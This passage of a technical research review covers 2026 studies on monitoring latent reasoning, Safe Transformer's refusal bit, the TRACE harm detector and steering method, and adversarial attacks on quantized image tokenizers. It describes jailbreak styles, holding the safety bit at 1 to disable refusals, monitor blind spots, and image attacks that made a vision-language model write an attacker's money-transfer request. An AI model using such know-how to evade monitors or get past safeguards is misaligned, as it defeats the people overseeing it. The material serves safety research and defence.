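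Forcing the model to stop after four codes lowered average accuracy by 12.4 percentage points, which is some evidence that it uses the codes. But the researchers didn't exchange codes between problems, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues did with continuous vectors, or replace single codes to see whether the answer changed as expected from the translation.

The decoder may also become less reliable during reinforcement learning, because it stays frozen while the language model changes. The model could start using a code in a way that no longer matches its translation. The reward for useful translations discourages this only weakly, because the language model that judges the translation is also given the problem and may solve it without using the translation.

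### Does a finite list help a monitor?

As with any codebook, a program can log, count and swap DLR's codes, and it could also flag unusual sequences of them. But a finite list of codes doesn't include their meanings. Unlike the word "divide", which people understood before anyone trained a language model, a DLR code means only what the encoder, decoder and language model have learned to do with it.

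The codes probably can't have simple definitions either. Each stands for roughly 20 tokens of text, and because there are vastly more than 10,000 possible passages of that length, a code must be shared by many different passages. The decoder has to infer the passage from the neighboring codes and from what math solutions usually look like. The study doesn't report what the passages that share a code have in common, which is the first thing to check before giving a code a meaning.

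No study appears to have tested whether discrete latent reasoning is easier to monitor than continuous latent reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) provides the closest evidence, by comparing written and continuous reasoning. They gave a 1-billion-parameter language model each question with and without a hint, such as a user saying what they think the answer is. A monitor saw only the version with the hint and had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The hints were always correct, so the monitor couldn't succeed just by looking for wrong answers.

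The researchers compared written reasoning with two continuous methods, CODI and SIM-CoT. Some monitors read text. For the continuous methods, this text came from matching the latent vectors to vocabulary words. Other monitors were probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations as it wrote its answer. The table gives the probability that a monitor scores a random case in which the hint changed the answer higher than a random case in which it didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The figures for familiar data were calculated from the averages and changes that the study reports.

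| Reasoning | Monitor | Math, familiar data | Math, new data | General questions, familiar data | General questions, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Text | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Text | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

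Detecting a hint's influence depended more on the task and the monitor than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. In math, the written steps often revealed that influence. When the hint had changed the answer, the answer contradicted the last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On general questions, the model could write plausible support for whatever the hint suggested, so its text was less revealing. The latent methods did well on familiar general questions but lost much more on new ones.

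SIM-CoT has a decoder much like DLR's, trained to translate its latent vectors. On familiar math problems, monitors that read the translations scored 0.83, compared with 0.89 for those that read the simple vocabulary matches. On familiar general questions, monitors scored 0.80 with the translations, 0.77 with the vocabulary matches, and 0.79 with only the model's answer. The decoder had collapsed on those questions into repeating a pattern that began with "People". Training a decoder to produce readable text evidently does not ensure that the text is informative.

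Ferreira and colleagues ran a small test with one model, which they had trained to rely on one kind of hint. They leave open whether the signals would remain after reinforcement learning, which DLR uses. All the monitors in the table had learned from labeled examples of the behavior they were meant to detect. An ordinary language model without this training scored 0.88 on familiar math problems by reading the written reasoning. The study has no comparable result for latent reasoning, so its probes can substitute for visible reasoning only when developers already know what kind of misbehavior to look for and have examples of it.

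## Safety decisions made and recorded with codes, 2026

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but this training changes many weights, and the decision to refuse isn't stored in any single number in the model. Two projects from 2026 use discrete codes to make such decisions readable. Safe Transformer adds a single bit that switches a model between helping and refusing. TRACE attaches a read-out codebook to a frozen model, then uses the codes to help detect harmful answers and to steer the model away from them.

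### A switch halfway through the model

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, started with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 1 billion parameters that already follows instructions and refuses some requests. They inserted a module between the lower and upper halves of its layers. The module works in five steps:

1. An encoder reads the vectors h that the lower half has computed for the whole prompt.
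2. A linear layer turns the encoder's output at each token into 1 + H numbers. If the first number is above zero, the safety bit s is 1, which means "safe". Otherwise it is 0.
3. The other H numbers are meant to set the probabilities of H further bits, which together select one of 2ᴴ codes, called u.
4. Another linear layer turns s and u into a vector r.
5. An attention layer takes its queries from h and its keys and values from r, and the upper half continues from the result.

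Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers froze Llama and trained the encoder to classify 36,000 prompts. Half were ordinary instructions, and half had led to at least one unsafe answer in an earlier dataset. In the second stage, they paired each of 9,000 ordinary instructions with a helpful answer, with the bit fixed at 1, and with a stock refusal such as "I can't do that", with the bit fixed at 0. Because the prompt was the same in both cases, the model could only use the bit to determine which answer to give. This stage trained the layers that read the bit and small matrices added to the upper half of the model.

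When the model is in use, the program sets the bit once for each prompt, either from the encoder's output at the last token or from its average over all tokens. Every token of the answer then gets the same bit. An operator can also set the bit by hand.

The researchers tested the bit on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that deliberately resemble them.

| Version | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
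|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Original model, fine-tuned on the helpful answers | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Bit held at 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Bit held at 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set from the last token | 32.8% | 99.5% |
| Bit set from the average | 32.4% | 99.5% |

Setting the bit by hand controls the model almost perfectly. At 0 the model refuses everything, and at 1 it behaves much like the original. The errors come from the encoder, which sets the bit to 0 for about two thirds of the safe prompts. For example, the model refuses a programmer's routine request to explain how to kill a Python process.

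The encoder perfectly separated safe from unsafe prompts when tested on new prompts from the two collections used in training. The collections probably differ in style and subject as well as safety, so the encoder could have learned to tell them apart without learning what makes a request dangerous. XSTest is harder than everyday use, so the model probably answers more than a third of ordinary safe requests.

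### Attack success and its price

Feng and colleagues also measured how often harmful questions got harmful answers. They asked each question in four ways: directly, with a request to reason step by step, inside a staged conversation, and with extra text appended. The table shows the average over the four, for the version that sets the bit from the last token.

| Question set | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Safe Transformer |
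|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 27.30% | 10.05% | 6.40% |
| DangerousQA | 17.00% | 14.25% | 0.00% |
| CatQA | 28.09% | 25.46% | 0.18% |
| Average over all settings | 24.13% | 16.59% | 2.19% |

The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate of 0–0.7%, which is true of DangerousQA and CatQA but not of AdversarialQA. When text was appended to the AdversarialQA questions, 20.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.8% against the fine-tuned model. The researchers suggest that these questions differ from the training prompts and that the appended text shifts the encoder's output.

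Attack success is hard to interpret without the XSTest results, because none of the three sets contains harmless questions. A model whose bit was always 0 would refuse every prompt and score a perfect 0%. The study also lacks an obvious baseline, a classifier that prints a stock refusal if the prompt looks unsafe. Since the bit depends only on the prompt and a 0 always leads to a refusal, this simpler system could make the same decisions without changing the language model.

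Leaving the model unchanged would also avoid the loss of ability that the module caused. With the module, accuracy fell from 36.1% to 24.0% on GSM8K, which tests grade-school math, and from 46.2% to 41.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Fine-tuning on the same helpful answers without the module lowered the math score only to 33.6%, so the fine-tuning data alone doesn't explain most of the drop. Feng and colleagues note that the training data contained no math, and suggest that the module's compression may also remove the steps of a calculation.

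### Why the module isn't a true bottleneck

That last explanation assumes that information about the prompt has to pass through the code. Feng and colleagues call the module a discrete information bottleneck and describe u as carrying the meaning needed to write an answer. But when the model is in use, the program ignores the encoder's probabilities for u and draws those bits at random. If the upper layers received only s and u, they would have information about whether to help but none about what the question was.

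The training does not optimize u to carry meaning either. In the first stage, the only loss on each of these bits is ln 2 minus the entropy of its probability. This loss is about 0.37 at a probability of 0.9 and zero at 0.5, so minimizing it moves every bit toward being random. In the second stage, the encoder is frozen and the bits are random from the start.

The design comes from *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025), where the random code does have a purpose, which is to let a model fix some property of the whole text in advance, such as whether a review will be positive. During training, an encoder reads the full text and picks codes that help to predict it. A penalty limits how much information the codes can carry, but unlike Safe Transformer's penalty, it applies only above a threshold, so the codes can carry some. In a test with artificial sequences, a small model with a very low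 threshold did not use the code. With a higher threshold, it used the code to store the position of a target, and with the highest, it stored the entire sequence and then generated faulty text.

The content of the prompt must therefore reach the upper layers by another path. The attention layer takes its queries from h, the continuous vectors of the lower half. If the module adds its result to the residual stream, as Fleuret's does, h also reaches the upper layers directly. Feng and colleagues don't say whether their module does this.

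Their own experiment fits this account. They held the safety bit at 1 and generated answers with ten different random draws of u. The model named the capital of France in the same words all ten times, but gave nine different answers when asked for three tips for staying healthy. So u varies the wording but does not supply the facts.

In this report's terms, the module is a one-bit switch beside a continuous stream, so a log of the bit can explain only part of the model's behavior. With the bit at 1, the model still refused 39% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, because the refusals Llama learned earlier remain in its weights. The log would show "safe" next to each of those refusals. When the bit is 0, the log records that the encoder classified the prompt as unsafe but not why, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the word "kill" was the problem in the programming question.

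Feng and colleagues also credit the bottleneck with stopping attacks that use chains of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the encoder detects the harmful question inside the longer prompt.

### Who can set the bit

Setting the bit by hand requires access to the model's internals. On a hosted service, only the operator has that access, so users can influence the bit only through what they write. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the override can be misused and say a deployed system would need to control access to it.

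If the developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can hold the bit at 1. For this model, that would add little danger, because it would then refuse about as many unsafe prompts as the original Llama, which people can already download. The risk would be greater if developers relied on the bit and put less effort into training the model itself to refuse. The encoder's mistakes can have the same effect as holding the bit at 1, because any harmful prompt it marks as safe reaches a model that refused only 39% of the unsafe prompts in the test.

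The bit also can't respond to what the model writes. If a prompt looks harmless but the answer turns harmful halfway through, the bit stays at 1.

### TRACE: from codes to a running risk

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer as the model writes it. It uses codebooks built for three frozen models, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and InternLM3, each with about 8 billion parameters. Each codebook has 800 codes for the activations of one layer. The method extends CLVQ-VAE, the same group's earlier method for finding codes that link two layers.

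The new codebooks learn partly from safety labels. An additional loss penalizes the quantizer for assigning tokens from harmful and safe answers to the same codes. After training, each code c gets a harmfulness score based on the number of training answers it appears in (N) and how many of those are harmful (H). If r is the share of all training answers that are harmful,

p = (H + 10r) / (N + 10).

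The score is (p − r) / (1 − r) if p is at least r, and (p − r) / r otherwise, so it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 40% of the training answers are harmful, so r = 0.4. A code that appears in 20 answers, 17 of them harmful, has p = (17 + 4) / (20 + 10) = 0.7 and a score of 0.5. A code that appears in only two answers, both harmful, has p = (2 + 4) / (2 + 10) = 0.5 and a score of 0.17. The added 10 keeps rare codes from getting extreme scores by chance. TRACE treats every code with a score above zero as harmful and the rest as benign.

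As the model writes, a small recurrent network receives four inputs for each token: the activation itself, the average activation of the token's code, the code's harmfulness score, and a measure of how common the code is. It outputs a number qₜ between 0 and 1, which is the risk added by token t. The cumulative risk is

Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ).

If the first three tokens have risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the cumulative risk is 0.1 after the first token, 1 − 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.28 after the second, and 1 − 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.568 after the third. With a threshold of 0.5, the system raises an alarm at the third token and can stop the answer there. The alarm doesn't show exactly where the harm begins, because the detector learned from labels for whole answers.

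The cumulative risk can never fall, so small risks add up in a long answer. After about 700 tokens with a risk of 0.001 each, it reaches 0.5. On S-Eval, one of the two test sets, most false alarms were in the longest fifth of the safe answers. But an earlier detector that doesn't add up risks had the same problem, so the formula can't be the only cause.

### Detection compared with Kelp

In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) built that earlier detector, a small recurrent network that reads a model's activations without a codebook. They also created the test data from each model's own answers to prompts. Another language model, Kimi-K2, labeled the answers to the WildGuard prompts as harmful or harmless, and an evaluation from the creators of S-Eval labeled the rest. Garg and colleagues rebuilt Kelp because its public release includes no trained detectors for these data.

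The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful answers while the model is writing them. F1 is high only if a detector catches most harmful answers and most of its alarms are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Model and prompts | TRACE | Kelp, rebuilt | Kelp, originally published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, WildGuard | 0.837 | 0.803 | 0.833 |
| Qwen, S-Eval | 0.935 | 0.896 | 0.925 |
| Llama, WildGuard | 0.789 | 0.693 | 0.812 |
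| Llama, S-Eval | 0.961 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| InternLM, WildGuard | 0.734 | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| InternLM, S-Eval | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.903 |

TRACE beat the rebuilt Kelp in five of six settings. It beat the Kelp scores that Li and colleagues published in four settings, by at most 0.015, and fell short in the other two, by 0.02 and 0.04. Garg and colleagues say that Kelp's paper and code differ on some details, which may explain why their rebuilt version did worse. Using the layer that the Kelp paper recommends for Llama made almost no difference. Over the six settings, the published Kelp scores average 0.867 and TRACE's average 0.862, so there is little evidence that TRACE detects harm better than Kelp.

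Timing also matters, since readers see everything the model writes before an alarm. For InternLM on the WildGuard prompts, the researchers set both detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data. Both caught almost the same share of harmful answers, but Kelp typically raised its alarm after 3.7% of the answer and TRACE after 27.9%. TRACE raised its alarm earlier than Kelp in four of the other five settings.

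### What the codes contribute to detection

TRACE's detector reads both the raw activation and the code, so its accuracy alone can't show whether the codes help. Garg and colleagues therefore trained versions of the detector for Qwen that received only the activation or only the code.

| Detector input | WildGuard F1 | S-Eval F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation only | 0.844 | 0.934 |
| Code only | 0.795 | 0.916 |
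| Both | 0.837 | 0.935 |

Adding the codes to the activation made almost no difference. The researchers agree that the codes aren't the main source of the detector's accuracy and consider them valuable for steering and auditing instead.

The detector's score fell by only 0.02 to 0.05 when it used codes alone, even though one code out of 800 carries at most 9.6 bits and replaces an activation vector of 4,096 numbers. Much of this performance depends on the safety labels used to train the codebook. Without the loss that separates harmful from safe answers, the code-only score fell to 0.686 on WildGuard but barely changed on S-Eval.

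The code-only version would also leave a better record. Its alarms depend only on the sequence of codes, so an auditor with the log and the detector could recompute each alarm exactly, or replace one code and see whether the alarm disappears. Garg and colleagues chose the combined version, which gains 0.02 to 0.04 over the codes alone. Its alarms can't be recomputed from the codes, because two answers with identical codes can get different verdicts if their activations differ.

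### Edits toward the nearest benign code

Whenever the latest token maps to a harmful code, TRACE edits that token's activation before the model predicts the next token, even if no alarm has been raised. It finds the benign code with the closest average activation and subtracts the harmful code's average from the benign code's. It then rotates the token's activation toward the direction of this difference without changing the activation's length. The rotation covers a fraction λg of the angle between them, where λ is a strength the researchers choose and g is the harmful code's harmfulness score divided by the highest score of any code.

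Suppose the activation is (10, 0), the difference points along (0, 1), λ is 0.5 and g is 0.4. The angle between them is 90 degrees and the fraction is 0.2, so the activation turns by 18 degrees and becomes about (9.51, 3.09). If the token had mapped to a benign code, the activation would have stayed at (10, 0).

Tamkin and colleagues steered their models by switching on chosen codes. In TRACE, the code only determines whether to edit an activation and in which direction, and the model computes with the edited activation, which is still a continuous vector. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) describes a third approach, for image generators that build pictures from codes. The method finds directions that distinguish the code vectors used for harmful prompts from those used for safe versions of the same prompts, and removes these directions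 from the codebook.

Garg and colleagues compared TRACE with three other ways of preventing harmful answers. Self-Reminder adds instructions to the prompt telling the model to respond responsibly. Refusal-direction addition adds a vector that promotes refusal to the activations at every token. CAST adds such a vector only if the prompt meets a learned condition. Each cell gives two figures for the WildGuard prompts. The first is the attack success rate, the share of answers judged harmful among prompts that originally led to harmful answers. The second is the refusal rate among prompts whose original answers were safe.

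| Method | Qwen | Llama | InternLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87.3% / 24.8% | 85.4% / 30.7% | 84.1% / 23.3% |
| Self-Reminder | 28.9% / 32.6% | 59.2% / 35.6% | 56.1% / 24.0% |
| Refusal-direction addition | 0% / 96.5% | 0% / 92.7% | 0% / 99.9% |
| CAST | 27.8% / 49.0% | 70.9% / 42.7% | 29.7% / 46.6% |
| TRACE | 30.6% / 25.4% | 59.2% / 31.3% | 43.5% / 23.4% |

Adding a refusal direction has the same flaw as a safety bit stuck at 0, whereas TRACE left the refusal rate almost unchanged. On these prompts, TRACE reduced attacks about as much as Self-Reminder for two models and more for the third. It did better on the S-Eval prompts, where attack success fell from 63.4% to 6.2% for Qwen, from 76.6% to 11.0% for Llama and from 79.5% to 24.9% for InternLM. These final rates were lower than with Self-Reminder or CAST for all three models, and the refusal rate changed by at most 1.2 percentage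 points.

The refusal rate can stay steady even if the safe answers change. Many of the original safe answers were refusals, and the total would stay the same if the model dropped some of these and refused as many other requests instead. The program counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so it would miss an answer that had turned into nonsense.

Of 200 originally safe answers tested per setting, between 11 and 26 passed a basic check of text quality before steering but failed it after steering at the chosen strength. The harmful answers became repetitive. For Llama on WildGuard, on average only 39% of the three-word sequences in a steered answer were distinct. The chosen settings missed one of the researchers' four quality limits in three of the six cases. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop in attack success may come from broken text rather than a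 shift toward harmless content.

Stronger edits make this trade-off worse. When the researchers ignored the harmfulness scores and edited every harmful code at full weight, attack success for Qwen on WildGuard validation prompts fell from 41% to 17%, but the number of safe answers that newly failed the quality check rose from 10 to 30 out of 200.

### What an auditor could read

TRACE logs each token's code, the running risk, and the source and target codes of each edit. To make the log readable, the researchers had the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite name the codes for Qwen on the WildGuard prompts. For each code, Gemini received 25 excerpts from training answers, each ending at a token with that code, and described any pattern they shared. It did this three times with different samples, and the researchers kept a name only if at least two descriptions agreed.

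Of the 800 codes, 796 appeared in enough answers to test, and 422 of these got a name. The named codes cover 46.4% of the tokens in the test answers. Gemini also classified the patterns by harmfulness, and its classifications agreed for 392 codes, of which 32 were harmful, 126 benign and 234 neutral. Names include "Instructional guides for cyberattacks and data exploitation" and "Refusal of harmful requests". This is a fairer sample than a few hand-picked codes, because the researchers tried to name almost the whole codebook and reported the failures. Agreement between descriptions doesn't show that a name is accurate, and the study didn't test whether the names can be used to predict where a code will appear in new text.

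The log is most useful when something goes wrong, for instance when the detector stops a harmless answer. The table shows the average makeup of the log for each kind of outcome, with consecutive repeats of a code counted once. For answers that set off an alarm, the table covers only the part of the log before the alarm.

| Outcome | Answers | Harmful codes | Benign codes | Neutral or disputed codes | Codes without a name |
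|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | 251 | 5.95% | 1.01% | 17.28% | 75.75% |
| False alarm | 65 | 4.95% | 1.31% | 17.40% | 76.34% |
| Missed harmful answer | 33 | 1.66% | 8.34% | 25.15% | 64.85% |
| Safe answer, no alarm | 1,376 | 0.23% | 26.60% | 31.52% | 41.65% |

An auditor could easily tell an alarm from a quiet safe answer, but correct and false alarms look almost the same. Three quarters of the entries before an alarm have no name. The named codes in false alarms often describe instructional, educational or fictional writing, which also occurs in harmful answers. This suggests to a developer what may cause false alarms, but a developer can't use these shares to identify an individual one.

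The log contains the actual reason for each edit, because the code alone determines whether an edit happens, its direction and the fraction of the angle it covers. The log also shows that, in a run over the test prompts, TRACE edited 283 of the 284 answers in the harmful group and 1,081 of the 1,441 in the safe group. It changed about 63% of the tokens in the harmful group but only 11% in the safe group.

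Those edits are harder to explain in words, because both the source and the target code had names in just 7.9% of the 462,924 edits. Only 79 of the edited answers in the harmful group contained an edit from a code that Gemini had labeled harmful to one it had labeled benign, and these edits involved only five pairs of codes. The most common, from the code for cyberattack guides to "Information request refusal", appeared in 30 answers.

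## Adversarial attacks on quantized representations, 2026

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input that is chosen to make a network fail, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. Anyone who relies on codes to log what a model is doing, or to decide whether it should refuse, needs to know whether such a change can alter the codes. Most of the evidence comes from images. In 2026, two studies attacked image tokenizers, networks that turn a picture into a sequence of codes for a larger model to read.

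### Why a quantizer might protect a network

A disturbance that leaves a vector inside its cell does not change the quantizer's output, as in the theorem about the key-value bottleneck. Some researchers have therefore proposed quantization as a defense.

Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, rounded each number that an agent observes to one of 4 to 16 learned values. With fewer values, each one covers a wider range, so an attacker has to alter the observation more to change the rounded value, but the agent also gets less information. They scored agents from 0 to 100 by average performance over attacks of increasing strength. Across five simulated control tasks, the average score was 63 without rounding, 69 with evenly spaced values and 74 with learned ones. In the Atari game Freeway, an attack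 that reduced an ordinary agent's score to zero lowered the quantized agent's score only from 33.5 to 32.9. But in Pong, a stronger attack lowered the quantized agent's score from 21 to −20.3, close to the worst possible score.

*Vector Quantisation for Robust Segmentation* (Santhirasekaram, Kori and colleagues, 2022) puts a codebook in the middle of a network that outlines organs in medical scans. The researchers tried to calculate how large a shift the codebook could absorb, using half the average distance between a code and its nearest neighbor. The codes were too unevenly spaced for this average to serve as a guarantee. On every dataset, the standard deviation of the half-distance was larger than its mean. Random noise, even at 30%, hardly changed the quantized vectors, but the researchers left adversarial attacks to future work.

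### Why an attacker can get past it

An attacker can push an input directly toward the nearest boundary between codes, which random noise rarely does. In the four-code example, a tiny push in that direction is enough to change the code assigned to an input like (0.51, 0.2).

The layers before the quantizer can also amplify a change to the input. Suppose the quantizer receives a vector that is 0.3 from the nearest boundary, and an attacker changes the network's input by 0.02. If each of three earlier layers triples the change, it reaches the quantizer as 0.54, which is enough to cross the boundary if the change is in the right direction.

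In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found this effect in image classifiers whose hidden layers rounded every activation to one of a few evenly spaced levels. Rounding to 5 bits left one classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged (94.7%, compared with 94.8%) but lowered its accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 30.2%. Rounding removed small changes in the activations but enlarged those big enough to push an activation to another level. They then added a training penalty that discouraged layers from amplifying differences. With the penalty keeping changes small before they were rounded, the 5-bit network was slightly more robust than the unrounded one, with 51.8% accuracy under attack compared with 49.1%.

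### Robustness that comes from blocked gradients

An attacker usually searches for a harmful change by computing how the loss depends on the input, then adjusting the input step by step to raise the loss. A quantizer's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust the input. The search then fails even if harmful changes exist, which makes the network look robust when it isn't.

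Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. One of the six, which replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off values, had appeared to keep accuracy at 50% under attack. The new attack reduced this to 0%. It computed outputs with the real rounding rule and gradients with a smooth approximation, much as the straight-through estimator does in training.

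A fair test is therefore adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to get around it. Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of blocked gradients, such as random sampling finding failures that the gradient search misses. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues caution in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that these signs don't cover every case, so a defense that shows none of them may still block gradients. Luu and colleagues count the quantizer's lack of a gradient as an advantage and report no attack designed to get around it, so their agents may be less robust than they appear.

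Even the straight-through estimator can make an attack too weak, as *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) found for speech. Recordings went through an audio compressor with several codebooks, each quantizing what the previous ones left over, and then to a speech recognizer. At one attack strength, the recognizer got 77% of words wrong without the compressor. With the compressor, a straight-through attack on the whole system produced an error rate of only about 7%, close to the 5% for clean recordings. A second attack, using an approximation that takes the positions of the codes into account, raised error rates substantially, especially with few or a moderate number of codebooks, and largely removed the apparent advantage of a moderate number.

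### Image tokenizers and a defense that retrains the encoder

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (February 2026) describe *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* as the first study of its topic. They attacked TiTok, which turns an image into 128 codes from a codebook of 8,192; UniTok, which uses eight codebooks of 4,096 codes each; and FlexTok. In the main tests, the attacks could change each color value by at most 2 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. Some attacks targeted the whole system and used the correct labels. Others only pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its original position, which requires no labels and no access to the model that uses the codes. In classification, these label-free attacks were often nearly as effective as those on the whole system.

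The proposed defense is a form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples created during training. The retrained encoder has to produce, for an attacked image x + δ, the same vectors that the original encoder produced for the clean image x. For each image, training minimizes

max over δ of Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ,orig(x)‖²,

where hᵢ is the vector for the i-th code before quantization. The codebook and everything after it stay frozen, so the new encoder can replace the old one in any system that uses the tokenizer. It doesn't have to match the old vectors exactly, because a vector that lands in the right cell gives the right code.

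The table shows accuracy under attacks on the whole system. The retrained encoders learned from attacks of up to 8 steps per color value.

| Task and tokenizer | Original, no attack | Original, attack of 2 | Original, attack of 4 | Retrained, no attack | Retrained, attack of 2 | Retrained, attack of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 10 easy classes (TiTok) | 93.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 89.6% | 69.0% | 48.8% |
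| Classification, ImageNet (UniTok) | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.3% | 40.3% | 23.6% |
| Retrieval from an image and text (TiTok) | 71.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Questions about images, average of three sets (UniTok) | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |

The original tokenizers offered almost no protection. In a few published examples, attackers also made a language model that used UniTok describe a different picture or write a message they chose, such as a request to transfer money. With the retrained encoder, the captions in these examples still described the original picture.

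Retraining restored much of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 4 to 10 percentage points. Training on weaker attacks made this drop smaller but gave less protection. Protection also weakens against larger changes. When label-free attacks changed color values by up to 16, the retrained UniTok's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 3.8%.

The researchers also compared their encoder-only method with adversarial training of a whole classifier, which took 2.2 times as long per training step. The classifier did better on its own task, with 79.4% accuracy under attack compared with 64.4% for the encoder-only method. But when they moved its tokenizer into a retrieval system, accuracy on two sets of unattacked images was 32% and 15%, compared with about 60% for the encoder-only method.

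The evaluations used straight-through gradients, which underestimated vulnerability in the speech study, so the reported accuracy of the retrained systems under attack may be somewhat too high. This doesn't affect the finding that the original tokenizers fail. The evaluations didn't include a matching tokenizer without a codebook, so they don't show whether quantization made these systems more or less vulnerable.

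### Medical images: damage depends on how the codes are used

*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) builds on the February study and tests four tokenizers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and images of skin lesions. One tokenizer, VQ-16, has a single learned codebook, and another uses finite scalar quantization (FSQ). UniTok and MedITok share a design with eight codebooks, but MedITok was trained on medical images.

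The researchers call each way of using a tokenizer's output a path. On the reconstruction path, a decoder turns the codes back into an image, which a classifier diagnoses. On the token path, a simple classifier works directly on the quantized vectors. The table gives each path's AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the classifier ranks every pair wrongly. The supervised attack uses the diagnosis and the reconstruction path's classifier, while the label-free attack uses only the tokenizer.

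| Tokenizer | Reconstruction, no attack | Reconstruction, supervised | Reconstruction, label-free | Token path, no attack | Token path, supervised | Token path, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 |
| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 |

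For MedITok, the supervised attack breaks the reconstruction path and the label-free attack breaks the token path. The pattern is much weaker for the other three tokenizers at this attack strength, because the label-free attack only moderately damages their token path. The reconstruction path collapses because the image classifiers at its end fail completely when attacked without a tokenizer, and quantization didn't protect them. The supervised attack never targeted the token path's classifier, so that path's higher scores don't show that it would survive an attack that did.

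MedITok was the most accurate on clean images but the most fragile on the token path. Its medical training evidently didn't make it robust, although the comparison with UniTok can't show that this training made it fragile.

A control experiment separated the effect of changing a vector's code from the effect of moving the vector far past the boundary. It used a version of the label-free attack whose objective gave no further reward for pushing a vector once its code had changed. This version changed 99.3% of MedITok's codes, slightly more than the full attack's 98.6%, but the token path's AUC stayed at 0.868. The full attack moved the vectors more than twice as far. For the learned codebooks, how far the attack moves the vectors matters more than how many codes change, probably because a code just across the boundary often has similar effects. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had found something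 similar with TiTok, where even failed attacks at the larger strength changed about 125 of the 128 codes, so an auditor would learn little about the damage from counting changed codes alone.

The label-free attack also worked on LLaVA-Med, a language model that answers questions about medical images and uses MedITok as its image encoder. The test used 99 questions that the model had previously answered correctly about the type of image or the part of the body shown. At the highest attack strength, it answered 1% correctly, compared with 98% under both the control attack and random noise of the same size. The attack also caused serious diagnostic errors, though in small samples. The model classified as diseased all seven healthy retinas it had previously judged correctly, and it classified all six malignant skin lesions as benign.

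### Which defenses held

None of the six defenses that Loughzali and colleagues tried protected both paths against every attack. Adding random noise to the image worked best on the token path, where it raised MedITok's AUC under the strongest label-free attack from 0.104 to 0.828. The noise did almost nothing for VQ-16 and FSQ, and they report no adaptive test of this defense. Retraining the decoder raised MedITok's reconstruction AUC from 0.697 to 0.869 but can't help the token path, which doesn't use the decoder.

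Adaptive attacks on the reconstruction path reduced the AUC to about zero for all three learned-codebook tokenizers, whether the encoder, the decoder or both had been retrained. FSQ kept some accuracy on two of the three image collections, with AUCs from 0.014 to 0.781. The researchers conclude that the earlier gains came from blocked gradients.

This result doesn't directly refute the February defense. The medical team retrained its encoders on only 128 images and with a different objective, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the whole ImageNet training set. They also measured substantial accuracy under attacks on the complete system.

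Another defense adds noise at the quantizer and takes a majority vote over repeated runs. It mathematically guarantees that small enough changes won't alter the vote, but the supervised attack still reduced its AUC to zero. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the vote is correct. With FSQ, the method certified at least 98% of images in two collections, but its accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

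### From images to text memory and safety decisions

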